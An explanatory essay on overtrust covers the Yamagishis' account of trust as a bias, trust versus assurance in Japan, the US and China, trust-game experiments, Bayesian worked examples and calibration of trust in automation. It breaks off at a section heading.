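# Overtrust as overestimating a partner's good will, and reliance on automated advice

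## What did Yamagishi and Yamagishi mean by trust?

Overtrust means trusting someone or something more than they deserve, or more than one has reason to. Researchers often apply the word to technology, for example when a clerk relies on an automated adviser that makes more mistakes than the clerk thinks. Social psychologists who study trust between people reached a related idea separately. In 1994, Toshio Yamagishi and Midori Yamagishi described trust itself as a bias towards expecting good will from a partner when one knows too little about the partner to be sure. They wrote about people in Japan and the United States and did not discuss machines.

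### Competence, incentives and good will

Suppose a buyer finds a used camera on an online marketplace, and the seller, a stranger, wants the money first. The seller could send the camera, send one with a cracked lens, or send nothing, and the buyer cannot tell which from the listing. The buyer faces social uncertainty, which means that a partner could gain by harming you and you cannot tell whether they will. Wang and Yamagishi (1999), in *信任的中、日、美比较研究*, a Chinese-language comparison of trust in China, Japan and the United States, give the example of a market full of counterfeits, where sellers profit from the fakes and customers cannot identify them.

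The buyer may still expect a working camera to arrive. The seller may clearly know how to test a shutter and pack a lens. The marketplace may hold the money until the parcel arrives and ban sellers who cheat, so the seller earns more by being honest. Or the buyer may think the seller is a decent person who would not cheat a stranger even if it were profitable. These expectations are about competence, incentives and good will, respectively. The Yamagishis use the word "trust" only for the expectation of good will.

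The distinction between competence and good will comes from the sociologist Bernard Barber. Wang and Yamagishi illustrate it with a patient about to be operated on by a young, inexperienced surgeon. The patient may well be nervous about the surgeon's skill, but does not suspect the surgeon of planning murder. Yamagishi and Yamagishi leave competence out of their definition of trust.

Other researchers define trust differently. *Towards a unified measure of general interpersonal trust*, a paper on how to measure trust in people at large, includes a belief in the other person's competence and reliability among the core features of trust. Kanazawa, Kwantes and Watanabe's *Examining Trustworthiness in Canadian and Japanese Cultural Context* summarises a widely used scheme by Mayer and colleagues, in which a trustworthy person has three qualities: ability, benevolence (having the truster's interests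 at heart) and integrity (holding to acceptable moral standards). The Yamagishis' notion of good will is looser because it combines benevolence and integrity. A camera seller who is honest on principle but cares nothing for the buyer has integrity without benevolence, and the Yamagishis' questionnaire would not separate the two because it asks about honesty and kindness together.

The Yamagishis cared most about the distinction between good will and incentives. They call an expectation of cooperation that rests on the partner's incentives "assurance". Wang and Yamagishi's example is a rice market with public scales on which customers can check the weight of their purchases. A seller who tampers with his own scales pays a fine, and knows it. The customer expects an honest weight because honesty is in the seller's interest, and doesn't need an opinion of the seller's character. More recently,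 *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025) restated the point that this kind of expectation needs no belief in the other person's benevolence, because it rests on both sides' knowledge of the incentives around the relationship.

People confuse the two. Kanazawa and colleagues describe an experiment by Terai and colleagues (2003) with a repeated game in which each player decided how far to depend on a partner and, separately, whether to cooperate. While the game went on, players cooperated 95.1% of the time, since a player who cheated could expect to suffer for it in the next round. In the final game, which had no next round, only half of them cooperated. Yet most players trusted a partner who had cooperated earlier. They had seen the partner cooperate when there was an incentive to do so, and had credited this to the partner's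 character. The camera buyer makes the same mistake if, after ten smooth purchases through the marketplace, he sends cash to a seller who offers to deal privately.

### The 1994 definition

In *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994), the Yamagishis define trust as "a cognitive bias in the evaluation of incomplete information" about a partner or potential partner. They distinguish it from assurance, the perception of incentives that lead the partner to cooperate. A buyer with complete information would know what the seller was going to do and would not need trust. Trust is a bias because it affects how a person interprets the evidence. Given the same sparse listing, a more trusting buyer judges the seller to be more decent.

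UBC Sauder's *Trust in People*, a catalogue entry for the 1994 questionnaire, defines trust more plainly as the "expectation of goodwill and benign intent". An expectation can be accurate, whereas "bias" usually suggests an error. This literature uses both phrases, and the difference between them makes it awkward to say what the questionnaire measures.

The Yamagishis call this bias trust, and do not treat it as an excess of something healthy. The label "overtrust" comes from later work. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a paper on AI ethics, uses it for a user whose trust in a technology does not match the technology's trustworthiness, and who may therefore use the technology when it is unsafe. This later definition compares trust with the system's actual performance. The 1994 definition concerns how people handle incomplete information, so a truster can show the bias towards a seller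 who turns out to be honest.

The Yamagishis also separate general trust from trust in a particular person. General trust is a default expectation about the good will of people at large, and it matters most when the truster knows nothing about the partner except that the partner is human. Trust in a particular person develops as the truster gets to know that person. The questionnaire covers it with items such as "I trust a person I know well more than one whom I don't know."

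In *Trust and commitment formation* (1995), Yamagishi, Yamagishi and colleagues report an experiment simulating trade between buyers and sellers. Social uncertainty made buyers more likely to commit, meaning to stay with a known partner although better ones may be available. Commitment raised a buyer's trust in that particular seller. But buyers with more general trust formed fewer commitments, as Kanazawa and colleagues report.

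Wang and Yamagishi compare two surveys that show how much acquaintance can matter. The psychologist Peng Siqing asked 185 residents of Beijing how at ease they would feel in eight situations, such as lending a large sum without a written note or handing over a house key, with six kinds of people ranging from strangers to devoted friends. Wang and Yamagishi put the same questions to 180 students in Sapporo. The relationship alone accounted for 92.8% of the variation that relationship and situation together explained in Beijing, and 83.8% in Sapporo. These answers mix trust with assurance, as Wang and Yamagishi acknowledge, because a close friend has both a known character and a friendship to lose.

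### A puzzle about Japan

The distinction between trust and assurance answered a puzzle. Observers commonly believed that Japanese society, and especially Japanese business, relied on trust, but surveys kept finding less trust among Japanese than among Americans. Yamagishi, in *Cross-societal experimentation on trust*, traces the belief to Japan's reputation for harmony within groups and mutual cooperation, and notes that the political scientist Francis Fukuyama grouped Japan with the United States and Germany as countries with high general trust. In a study with representative national samples, 47% of 1,571 Americans said that one can trust most people, compared with 26% of 2,032 Japanese. Asked whether people mostly try to be helpful or mostly look out for themselves, 47% of the Americans and 19% of the Japanese chose "helpful".

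The Yamagishis argue that much of what observers took for trust in Japan was assurance. Members of a *keiretsu*, a group of firms tied together by long-standing trade and cross-shareholdings, can count on one another because a firm that cheated would lose its place in the network. These ties make firms secure within the network but give them little reason to form a view about strangers. The title of Yamagishi's (2011) chapter, *Assurance in Japan, Trust in the US*, summarizes this argument. The same reasoning supports his theory that general trust frees people from committed relations.

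To test predictions from this account, the Yamagishis surveyed 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents. According to UBC Sauder, the scale has 30 items in six groups: general trust, caution in dealing with others, trust based on knowledge of a person, the usefulness of personal relations, the importance of reputation, and the respondent's own honesty. Six items measure general trust. In three of them, respondents rate how far they agree that people are mostly honest, trustworthy, and kind and good at heart. The other three items are that most people trust others, that people respond to trust by being trustworthy, and that the respondent is trustful.

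Most of the predictions held. The Americans trusted people in general more, attached more importance to reputation and described themselves as more honest and fair. The Japanese saw more use in dealing with others through personal relations. The questionnaire tested this attitude with statements such as one about doctors examining patients more carefully when an acquaintance has referred them.

Wang and Yamagishi later published the averages for eight items, the six above and two more, each rated from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Overall, the Americans averaged 3.74 and the Japanese 3.36. The gap is a little over half a standard deviation, so the two populations overlap a good deal. The gap is largest on "most people are trustworthy", where the Americans averaged 3.56 and the Japanese 2.64. But the Japanese scored higher on whether people respond in kind when others trust them (4.29 against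 3.93).

Neither sample was nationally representative. Students made up about four-fifths of the Japanese sample and about half of the American one, though Wang and Yamagishi report that Americans scored higher both among students and among other adults. Their table includes 443 Americans, while the original survey had 501, and they do not explain the difference. Since the representative surveys found a difference in the same direction, the finding that Americans report more general trust looks solid.

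The explanation for Japan's low general trust is less secure. Jagodzinski, Duelmer and colleagues (2019), in *General Trust in a Changing Society*, reanalysed national surveys that ran in Japan from 1978 to 2013. If committed relations hold general trust down, a preference for such relations should have had a marked effect on the level of trust over those 35 years, but their analysis casts doubt on that hypothesis. Education had a strong positive effect on general trust and age a weak one. These findings leave the distinction between trust and assurance intact, but they weaken the claim that assurance is why general trust is low in Japan.

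### The Chinese follow-up

In May 1997 Wang and Yamagishi gave the questionnaire to 663 people in the Chinese province of Yunnan, most of them students. They reasoned that personal connections (*guanxi*) bind people even more tightly in China than business networks do in Japan, and predicted that general trust would be lower in China than in Japan. The overall average was higher in China, at 3.56 compared with 3.36 in Japan.

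In Japan and the United States, people who agreed with one general trust item tended to agree with the rest, so a single average describes their answers fairly well. In China, though, the eight items fell into three clusters. The table gives the average for each cluster, calculated from Wang and Yamagishi's item averages.

| Items | China | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human goodness (most people are honest, good and kind, trustworthy) | 4.02 | 3.10 | 3.66 |
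| Reciprocity (people return trust, people respond in kind) | 4.12 | 3.90 | 4.08 |
| Trusting conduct (I trust others, most people trust others, full trust usually ends happily) | 2.74 | 3.26 | 3.59 |
| All eight items | 3.56 | 3.36 | 3.74 |

Chinese respondents had the most favorable view of human nature but reported the least trusting behavior. The correlation between view and behavior was 0.31 in China, 0.49 in the United States and 0.56 in Japan. Wang and Yamagishi conclude that in China, believing in human goodness does not necessarily lead people to trust others, and they take the low behavior scores as support for their prediction.

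That reading is open to challenge. They had predicted lower general trust, and they narrowed the term to the conduct items after seeing the data. The "conduct" items are also statements on a questionnaire, and one of them (whether full trust usually ends happily) is about as clearly a belief as any item on the scale. China's rank also depends on which items are used. On the six items of the 1994 scale alone, the Chinese average 3.71, almost the same as the Americans at 3.75 and well above the Japanese at 3.38.

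Wang and Yamagishi also surveyed 56 Chinese students and spouses living in Sapporo. They averaged 3.74, the same as the Americans, and their answers formed the same single cluster as those in Japan and the United States. Wang and Yamagishi suggest that people who leave their *guanxi* behind lose assurance and have to learn trust. The idea is interesting, but the sample is small, and its members were older and better educated than the Yunnan respondents and had mostly lived in cities.

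### Does the scale measure a bias or a belief?

To call the belief that most people are honest biased, we would need to know how honest people actually are, and the questionnaire didn't measure that. The gap between Americans and Japanese could equally mean that Americans think too well of strangers, that Japanese respondents think too badly of them, or that both groups describe their own societies correctly and the societies differ. One of the Yamagishis' own results gives the last possibility some support. The Americans also rated themselves as more honest and fair, and if those ratings are even roughly accurate, an American who expects honesty from other Americans is not mistaken. The self-ratings may be biased too, though, because people who think too well of strangers may also think too well of themselves.

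A milder reading of "bias" preserves most of what the Yamagishis wanted. On this reading, a bias is a starting point that differs from person to person and pulls each person's interpretation of limited evidence toward it. Two camera buyers with different starting points will judge the same listing differently, and the general trust scale may well measure which of them starts higher. It cannot show whether either starts too high, because that depends on what belief the available information supports. If trust can exceed what is warranted, "warranted" has to mean supported by that information.

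The answers may not even accurately reflect what respondents believe. Wang and Yamagishi suggest that their Chinese respondents spoke so well of human nature because a Confucian education teaches that people are naturally good, and because people are socially expected to judge others generously. If someone agrees only out of courtesy, the answer is not evidence of a belief or a bias. Kanazawa and colleagues also note that scales of general trust often fail to predict whether people trust in the laboratory. In response to this problem, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues introduced a measure in 2015 that asked respondents both whether they believed others would honour their trust and whether they liked to be trusting people. It predicted behaviour better, which suggests that trusting behaviour depends partly on what people think of others and partly on the kind of person they want to be.

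### The trust game

To observe behavior, researchers use the trust game, an experiment in which one player can give money to another, who may return some or keep it all. Ermisch and Gambetta (2008), in *Do Strong Family Ties Inhibit Trust?*, ran a simple version with a near-representative sample of the British population.

1. An interviewer visits the first player, the truster, at home and gives her £10.
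2. The truster either keeps the £10, which ends the game, or passes it to a second player, the trustee. She knows nothing about him except that the experimenters have matched her with him at random.
3. If she passes the money on, the experimenters add £30, so that the trustee has £40.
4. The trustee either pays back £22 and keeps £18, or keeps the full £40. The interviewer does not learn which he chose.

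| Choices | Truster ends with | Trustee ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Truster keeps the money | £10 | £0 |
| Truster passes it on, trustee pays back | £22 | £18 |
| Truster passes it on, trustee keeps everything | £0 | £40 |

In a common variant, the truster chooses how much to send, so trust becomes a matter of degree. The experimenters triple that amount, and the trustee decides how much to return. FORRT, a teaching resource on research methods, attributes this variant to Berg and colleagues (1995).

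Only one of the three grounds for trust in the camera purchase applies under these rules. Paying back £22 takes no skill, so competence is irrelevant. There is no assurance either, because the players meet once and anonymously, and nobody can punish a trustee who keeps the money. The truster can rely only on his view of how a stranger behaves when free to take everything. Calling repayment good will is slightly generous, because trustees may also repay out of fairness or a sense of obligation.

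Ermisch and Gambetta set two conditions for calling the truster's act one of trust. If the trustee fails her, she must end up worse off than if she had kept her money, and her act must give him a selfish reason to fail her. Her decision depends on what she stands to gain or lose, how likely she thinks he is to pay, and how willing she is to risk exploitation. If she thinks he will pay with probability *p*, passing the money on brings her £22 × *p* on average, while keeping it brings her a certain £10. A truster who cares only about her average winnings therefore passes the money on when *p* is above 10/22, or about 45%. One who dislikes the thought of a stranger cheating her will want better odds.

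This makes the game a better test of conduct than any questionnaire, but still an imperfect test of belief. Two people who both put the chance of repayment at 50% may choose differently because one minds the risk more. Ermisch and Gambetta also point to players who pass the money on regardless of what they expect. An altruist would be happy for the trustee to keep all £40, and a person with a strict norm of equal treatment passes the money on because she thinks it is right, whatever the trustee then does. Neither has trusted the trustee, though both hand over the same £10 as a player who has. Passing the money on also doesn't reveal a bias by itself, since a truster who expects 60% of trustees to repay, in a population where 60% do, has made a sound investment. To find out whether a truster thinks too well of strangers, an experimenter has to ask her what she expects and compare her answer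 with the evidence she had and with what trustees do.

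## When does trust exceed what the information warrants?

An experimenter can judge whether a truster in the trust game is too sure of repayment by comparing the truster's belief with the evidence, with what the trustee does, or with how sure the truster needed to be for handing over the £10 to make sense. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions about the same person, and researchers who write about overtrust do not always state which comparison they are using.

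Evidence-relative overtrust means believing a partner is more trustworthy than the available information supports. The warranted belief is the probability that the information does support, and it stays the same however the partner turns out. Outcome-relative overtrust means trusting a partner or system more than its actual trustworthiness merits. How sure a person needs to be before acting depends on what she stands to gain or lose, so she can be sure enough to act, or not sure enough, without having misjudged anybody.

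Under the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trust is well-grounded only if the trustee is trustworthy, but it can be justified even when the trustee is not. The value of trusting can also justify it. For example, parents may leave teenagers in charge of the house in the hope of making them more responsible, knowing that the teenagers may well abuse the trust. That decision may be sensible even if the parents' low opinion of their children is accurate.

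### A friendly reply

Suppose a client with savings to invest writes to a financial adviser she knows nothing about. All the advisers in her town are competent, so her only concern is their good will. Sixty per cent are benign and recommend what is best for the client. The other 40% recommend whatever earns them the most commission. The adviser sends a friendly reply. This is weak evidence of good will, because 90% of the benign advisers send friendly replies and so do 60% of the others.

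Out of 100 advisers, 60 are benign, and 54 of those send a friendly reply. Of the 40 others, 24 do. That makes 78 friendly replies, 54 of them from benign advisers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

P(benign | friendly) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.54 / 0.78 ≈ 0.69

The reply raises the warranted belief that the adviser is benign from 0.60 to 0.69. A curt reply would have been more informative, lowering that belief to 6/22, or 0.27, because only 6 benign advisers send one, compared with 16 of the others.

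Suppose two clients, Ruth and Tom, get the same friendly reply. Ruth puts the chance that the adviser is benign at 0.69, and Tom puts it at 0.85. The table shows who overtrusts, and in which sense, once the adviser's character is known.

| | Ruth (0.69) | Tom (0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser proves benign | No overtrust | Evidence-relative only |
| Adviser proves not benign | Outcome-relative only | Both |

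Tom may get excellent advice and never learn that he was too sure. His error would show only over many cases, since he expects about 12 bad advisers among 78 friendly ones and there are 24. Ruth may lose her savings without having made a mistake, because she had allowed a 31% chance that this would happen.

Tom could have reached 0.85 in two ways. He may have started too high, assuming that 79% of advisers are benign, and then read the reply correctly. Or he may have started from the right figure, 0.60, and read too much into the reply. Benign advisers are 1.5 times as likely as the others to send a friendly reply, but he would have had to treat them as nearly four times as likely. An experimenter who records only the final 0.85 cannot tell which error he made.

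### Which standard do researchers use?

The Yamagishis' *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* describes a bias in how people handle incomplete information, so whether someone shows it depends on the evidence they have. By this definition, Tom shows the bias even if his adviser is honest, because he trusts more than his information warrants. Ruth's trust stays within what her information supports, so she does not show the bias even if her adviser is dishonest. The definition gives no rule for working out what the information supports, but Bayes' rule is a natural choice.

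Research on automation mostly compares trust with the facts. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) reviews work on how people rely on machines such as autopilots and navigation systems. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It uses "calibration" for the match between someone's trust in a system and what the system can do. On its graph of trust (vertical axis) against capability (horizontal axis), the diagonal is perfect calibration. A user above the diagonal overtrusts the system and may misuse it by relying on it where it fails, while a user below the diagonal distrusts it and may reject useful help.

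Lee and See also want trust to have good resolution and specificity, in addition to the right average level. Trust has good resolution if large differences in capability produce large differences in trust. It has specificity if it tracks the capability of particular functions of the machine and adjusts as that capability changes from moment to moment. If an autopilot held altitude perfectly but handled landings badly, a pilot with a single level of trust for the whole machine would overtrust it on landings.

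Lee and See's standard can be hard for a user to meet, as their case of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* shows. The ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. By Lee and See's definition, trust that had matched the working system became overtrust as soon as the system failed, whether or not anyone on board could have known. To show evidence-relative overtrust, an investigator would also have to find out what signs of trouble reached the crew and how the crew interpreted them.

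Engineers still have good reasons to prefer the outcome-relative standard. A machine does the same job thousands of times, so its trustworthiness is a measurable rate. If a system gives correct advice in 80% of cases, a user who expects 95% is overtrusting it by 15 percentage points. A single adviser's good will is not a rate. Ruth's adviser is either benign or not, so on a literal reading of the diagonal, any cautious estimate is too low if he is and too high if he isn't. Engineers can also change what the user sees. If a display gives a careful user every reason to trust a failing system, the display needs fixing. The user is not at fault by the evidence-relative standard, which is correct but does little to help engineers protect the ship.

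The outcome-relative standard is hard to apply when deciding whether to trust. Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, writing about trust between people, point out that nobody can know in advance whether trusting will turn out well, because nobody can take another person's trustworthiness for granted. Tom and Ruth therefore have to decide using only the evidence they have.

Later work on AI has largely followed Lee and See. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) collected the definitions in 65 papers from 2012 to 2022. Calibrated trust was the most common term, used in 16 papers, followed by appropriate reliance in eight and warranted trust in six. Mehrotra and colleagues call trust appropriate when a person believes an AI system is as trustworthy as it actually is, and call it over-trust when the person believes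 the system is more trustworthy than that. They accept that trust can be appropriate without much evidence. In their example, a visitor trusts a shopping website because it looks polished, though he knows little about the goods. His trust is still appropriate if the site happens to be as trustworthy as he believes.

A few of the definitions they quote refer to evidence instead. One requires the truster to have justified beliefs about the trustee's dispositions. Another requires good grounds for confidence in the other's good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. This second definition comes close to the Yamagishis' concern because it covers both good will and evidence, but it is more lenient. It would count Tom's trust as reasonable because he has no good grounds for expecting ill will, and it does not limit how confident he may be.

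Work on automation also uses the evidence-relative sense. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* uses "overtrust" to describe people who keep trusting somebody despite evidence that they should not. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* defines calibration as the match between a system's perceived capability and its actual performance, but automation bias as deferring to the system even when contradictory evidence is available. A user could therefore show automation bias and still be well calibrated, if the system was right and the contradictory evidence was misleading.

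#### Warranted trust as a matter of cause

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2021) call a user's trust in an AI model warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, a definition that fits neither standard exactly. They give the example of a user who trusts a model because it has an attractive interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together, because well-funded teams tend to build both, but making the model worse would not change the interface or the user's trust. The trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model happens to be good and does what the user trusts it to do.

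They propose a test based on this definition. The experimenter measures the user's trust, makes the model better or worse, and measures the trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how far the trust was warranted. This test is useful for detecting trust that doesn't depend on how well the model works, and asking users whether they trust the model could not replace it.

The test misses some evidence-relative overtrust, though. Tom would pass it because his trust responds to his adviser's good will, even though that trust is too high. Benign advisers send friendly replies more often, so if someone swapped his adviser for a worse one, a friendly reply would become less likely and his trust would tend to fall. The two standards can also conflict in the other direction. If a user knows that good interfaces tend to accompany good models, seeing a good interface gives him some evidence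 that the model is good. A modest rise in his confidence is correct by Bayes' rule, but Jacovi and colleagues would call it unwarranted because the model's quality did not cause it.

#### Over-trust between colleagues

Writing after a run of corporate scandals, the management researchers Goel, Bell and Pierce (2005) complained in *The perils of Pollyanna* that their field had treated trust as a good thing and paid little attention to its dangers. They define over-trust as trust that "exceeds that which is warranted given the conditions". This leaves open whether the conditions include facts that the truster could not know. Their motivating cases are defined by outcome, since they involve people who suffered by trusting untrustworthy organizations and individuals.

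In their model, most causes of overtrust affect the evidence a truster has about a partner or how carefully she considers it. The trustee's characteristics include perceived power and self-monitoring, the habit of adjusting one's behaviour to suit the audience. The truster's include past experience with trustees and habitual thinking. The situation contributes uncertainty, threat, dependence on others for one's work, and organizational routines.

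In the adviser example, self-monitoring would mean that the commission-hunters learn to write as warmly as everyone else, so that 90% of them send friendly replies too. A friendly reply would then carry no information, and the warranted belief would stay at 0.60. If Ruth knew about the change, her estimate of 0.69 would be too high. If she did not know, it would still fit her information, and the advisers would have deceived her even though she was careful.

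Goel, Bell and Pierce list three consequences of over-trust: judging the trustee leniently, noticing exploitation late, and taking more risks. The first two are failures to respond to new evidence, so an initial overestimate could make its own correction less likely. The third is a behavior, and whether it was a mistake depends on the stakes as well as on the belief about the trustee.

### How sure must a truster be before acting?

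Some philosophers hold that trusting someone is mainly a matter of assessing the risk in their expected behaviour, in order to gain the likely benefits of cooperation. The handbook chapter *Risk and Trust* (2012) traces this family of views to Thomas Hobbes. On such a view, a truster can ask how likely good behaviour must be before she should take the risk.

Let *p* be her belief that the adviser is benign, *G* what she gains by following good advice, and *L* what she loses by following bad advice, both measured against what she would get by ignoring him. If benign advisers always give good advice and the others always give bad advice, following brings her *p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L* on average. This is positive when

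*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

For Ermisch and Gambetta's trust game, with a gain of £12 and a loss of £10, the rule gives the same 45% as before.

The table shows how Ruth's and Tom's decisions depend on the loss when the gain is 10. The last column gives the true average result of following a friendly adviser, given that 69% of friendly advisers are benign.

| Loss | Belief needed | Ruth (0.69) | Tom (0.85) | True average result |
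|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.67 | Follows | Follows | +0.8 |
| 30 | 0.75 | Declines | Follows | −2.3 |
| 60 | 0.86 | Declines | Declines | −11.5 |

Tom's overestimate changes what he does only when the loss is between 22.5 and about 57. At a loss of 30, he expects to make an average of 4 but actually loses an average of 2.3. At a loss of 20 or 60, he is still too optimistic, but he makes the same choice as an accurate client, so his error doesn't reduce his payoff.

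An observer who sees a client follow an adviser therefore often cannot tell whether the client thinks too well of the adviser. With a loss of 20, both Ruth and Tom follow. An experimenter could raise the loss step by step and note where each of them stops. If they care only about average winnings, Ruth will stop at 22.5 and Tom at about 57, and the experimenter can infer their beliefs from these points. But, as in the trust game, people differ in how much they mind a loss. If Ruth treats a loss of 30 as though it were 20, she will follow at 30, as Tom does, even though her opinion of the adviser is accurate.

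Evidence suggests that trusters attend more to the stakes than to the partner. In *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, Evans and Krueger (2014) ran two trust game experiments that varied the truster's risk and the trustee's temptation (the reward for betraying the truster). Greater temptation makes betrayal more likely, so it should make trusters more careful. But trusters focused on what they themselves could win or lose, and gave temptation less weight than its effect on their expected winnings warranted. Such a person might hand over money to a strongly tempted partner without overestimating the partner's good will.

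Lee and See treat trust in automation as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, with intentions in between. An operator may trust an automated system but not use it, because she has no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than the system saves. Her workload and her confidence in her own skill also affect whether she relies on it. Under the rule for acting, someone who is good at the task gains less by following advice, so she needs a stronger belief that the advice is good before following it is worthwhile.

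Definitions of overtrust as behaviour ignore these complications. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, use "overtrust" for cases in which a person relies on an AI system although it is wrong. One paper in Mehrotra and colleagues' review measures appropriate trust as the share of tasks on which people used a model's prediction when it was correct and did not use it when it was wrong. Such measures are easy to collect, and they are useful because following wrong advice does harm. But Ruth would count as overtrusting when the loss is 20 and her adviser turns out to be a commission-hunter, although both her belief and her decision were correct. It is therefore clearer to call the behaviour overreliance and keep "overtrust" for beliefs and attitudes. Peters and Visser argue that reducing overtrust requires the ability to identify reasons not to rely on a system, not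 just less willingness to rely on it.

### Can reasonable people start from different beliefs?

The 0.69 figure assumes that 60% of advisers are benign. In ordinary life nobody tells people that number, so they start from their own estimate, which statisticians call a prior. If Tom comes from a town where 79% of advisers are benign and has no reason to think this town is different, his information warrants 0.85. A critic can fairly object that the warranted level of trust therefore has no single value, and that anyone who accuses Tom of overestimating is only comparing his prior with another one.

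The objection is serious for anyone hoping to measure evidence-relative overtrust with the general trust questionnaire, because the questionnaire does not record what respondents have seen of other people.

The objection is weaker than it seems, however. Reasonable people may disagree, but only within a range of defensible priors. If that range ran from 50% to 70% for someone in Tom's position, the friendly reply would support beliefs from 60% to 78%, so 85% would still be too high. Bayes' rule also limits how far a given piece of evidence may move someone from any prior. A client who accepts the stated reply rates but goes from 60% to 85% after the reply has read too much into it.

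Shared experience narrows the disagreement too. Suppose Ruth's prior of 60% and Tom's of 79% each carry as much weight as ten advisers already met. They then both learn whether each of 100 more advisers is benign, and 60 are. Ruth still expects 60% of advisers to be benign, and Tom now expects about 62%. After a friendly reply from the next adviser, Ruth would put the chance that this adviser is benign at 69%, and Tom would put it at 71%.

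An experimenter can answer most of the objection by giving participants the starting point. She can recruit a pool of advisers, find out which give honest advice, tell participants that 60% do, and draw an adviser at random for each participant. She can also state how often honest and dishonest advisers send friendly messages, or show participants enough past messages to learn the rates. Participants then all have the same relevant information, and 0.69 is the right answer for anyone who accepts it. Paying them for accurate probabilities gives them a reason to report what they believe rather than what sounds polite.

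Asking participants for the probability that the adviser is honest both before and after the message also helps. A participant who reads that 60% of the advisers are honest but answers 79% before seeing the message either doubts the experimenter or has ignored the figure. One who answers 60% at first and 85% after the message has read too much into it. Without the first question, the two would look the same, although only the second has misread the evidence about this particular adviser.

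Experiments that fix the prior may miss the bias in the Yamagishis' account. Because general trust is a default, the bias may lie mostly in the prior. An experimenter who tells participants that 60% of advisers are honest replaces their own expectation and can test only how they read the message. To study the default itself, she has to let participants bring their own expectations of strangers and compare the average expectation with how often those strangers prove trustworthy. A gap would show that the group as a whole is too optimistic or too pessimistic, but not that any one member had reasoned badly from what he knew.

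## Why might it pay to overestimate other people's good will?

People who expect too much honesty from strangers will lose money to the dishonest ones. Toshio Yamagishi argued that trusting people may still do better overall, because distrust keeps people with partners who are safe but second-rate. His argument is called the emancipation theory of trust because it holds that trust frees people from relationships that limit them.

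### How trust frees people from commitment

Suppose Mina runs a restaurant and has bought fish from the same wholesaler for years. A fish seller can pass off old stock as fresh, and she often cannot tell until she cooks it. This social uncertainty gives her good reason to stay with a seller who has not cheated her. The wholesaler also has a reason to stay honest, since he would lose a regular customer if she caught him cheating, so the relationship gives her assurance.

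Her loyalty has an opportunity cost, the better return she gives up by not dealing with someone else. This cost is small if the only other seller in town charges the same prices, but large if a new market opens with fifty sellers, many of them cheaper and better. In *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan*, the Yamagishis argue that commitment turns from an asset into a liability as this cost rises.

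But the sellers in the new market are strangers, and Mina has no assurance about any of them. She will try one only if she expects strangers to be decent. The Yamagishis describe general trust as a "springboard" that helps people overcome the "psychological inertia" of a committed relationship. Toshio Yamagishi later compared it to a booster rocket that lifts people off secure ground. Reiersen's *Trust as a booster* turns this image into a simple game.

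Under this theory, high trusters therefore have an advantage only where both social uncertainty and opportunity costs are high. Mina would not need trust to leave her wholesaler if sellers could not cheat, and she would gain nothing by leaving if no other seller offered a better deal.

### Would an accurate belief do just as well?

So far the argument explains why trusting strangers can be better than distrusting them. It does not explain why thinking too well of them could be better than being right about them. An economic model of Yamagishi's idea in *Exchange networks, markets and trust* (2019) helps to separate the two claims. In the model, a person who trades inside a network receives a payoff *c* for certain. If she trades with a stranger instead, she receives a larger payoff *b* when the stranger is honest and loses *e* when he is not. If she believes that a stranger is honest with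 probability *p*, she leaves the network when

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *e* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > (*c* + *e*) / (*b* + *e*)

Suppose Mina makes £5 on each crate of fish from her wholesaler. If she bought from a stranger instead, she would make £10 a crate if the stranger was benign and lose £5 if not. She should leave her wholesaler for a stranger if she puts the chance that the stranger is benign above 10/15, or about 0.67. If 70% of strangers are benign, leaving brings her £5.50 a crate on average (0.7 × £10 − 0.3 × £5), and an accurate belief of 0.70 is enough to make her leave. A higher belief would not improve her decision here, and in a worse market it might lead her to leave when she should stay, so nobody in this model can gain by overestimating good will.

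The Yamagishis' remark about inertia suggests that overestimating good will can help by offsetting a reluctance to leave a familiar partner. Suppose Mina is used to her wholesaler and dislikes change, so leaving feels like losing £1 a crate, although she loses no money. She now leaves only if she expects to make more than £6 a crate, which requires her to put the chance that a stranger is benign above 11/15, or about 0.73. With her accurate belief of 0.70, she stays and makes £5. Leo, who owns the restaurant next door, feels the same reluctance but puts the chance at 0.75, so he leaves and makes £5.50 on average.

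Leo's overestimate benefits him because it offsets his reluctance. It offsets the reluctance exactly when it equals the felt cost divided by (*b* + *e*), which here is 1/15, or about 7 percentage points. The table shows what three buyers with the same reluctance would do in markets of different quality.

| Strangers who are benign | Average from leaving | Accurate buyer | Buyer who is 5 points too high | Buyer who is 15 points too high |
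|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | £4.00 | Stays, £5.00 | Stays, £5.00 | Leaves, £4.00 |
| 70% | £5.50 | Stays, £5.00 | Leaves, £5.50 | Leaves, £5.50 |
| 80% | £7.00 | Leaves, £7.00 | Leaves, £7.00 | Leaves, £7.00 |

If the three kinds of market are equally common, the mild overestimator does best, averaging £5.83 a crate, followed by the accurate buyer at £5.67 and the strong overestimator at £5.50.

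This defence of the bias depends on whether the reluctance reflects a real preference. If Mina would be unhappy to drop an old friend, and would pay £1 a crate to avoid it, then leaving is worth only £4.50 to her and she is right to stay. Leo then has more money but is worse off. Mina could also notice that she is slow to change and allow for it, without revising her opinion of strangers. Overestimating good will therefore helps people who are reluctant for no good reason and do not correct for it. There may be many such people, but the theory needs evidence of that.

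### Untried partners teach nothing

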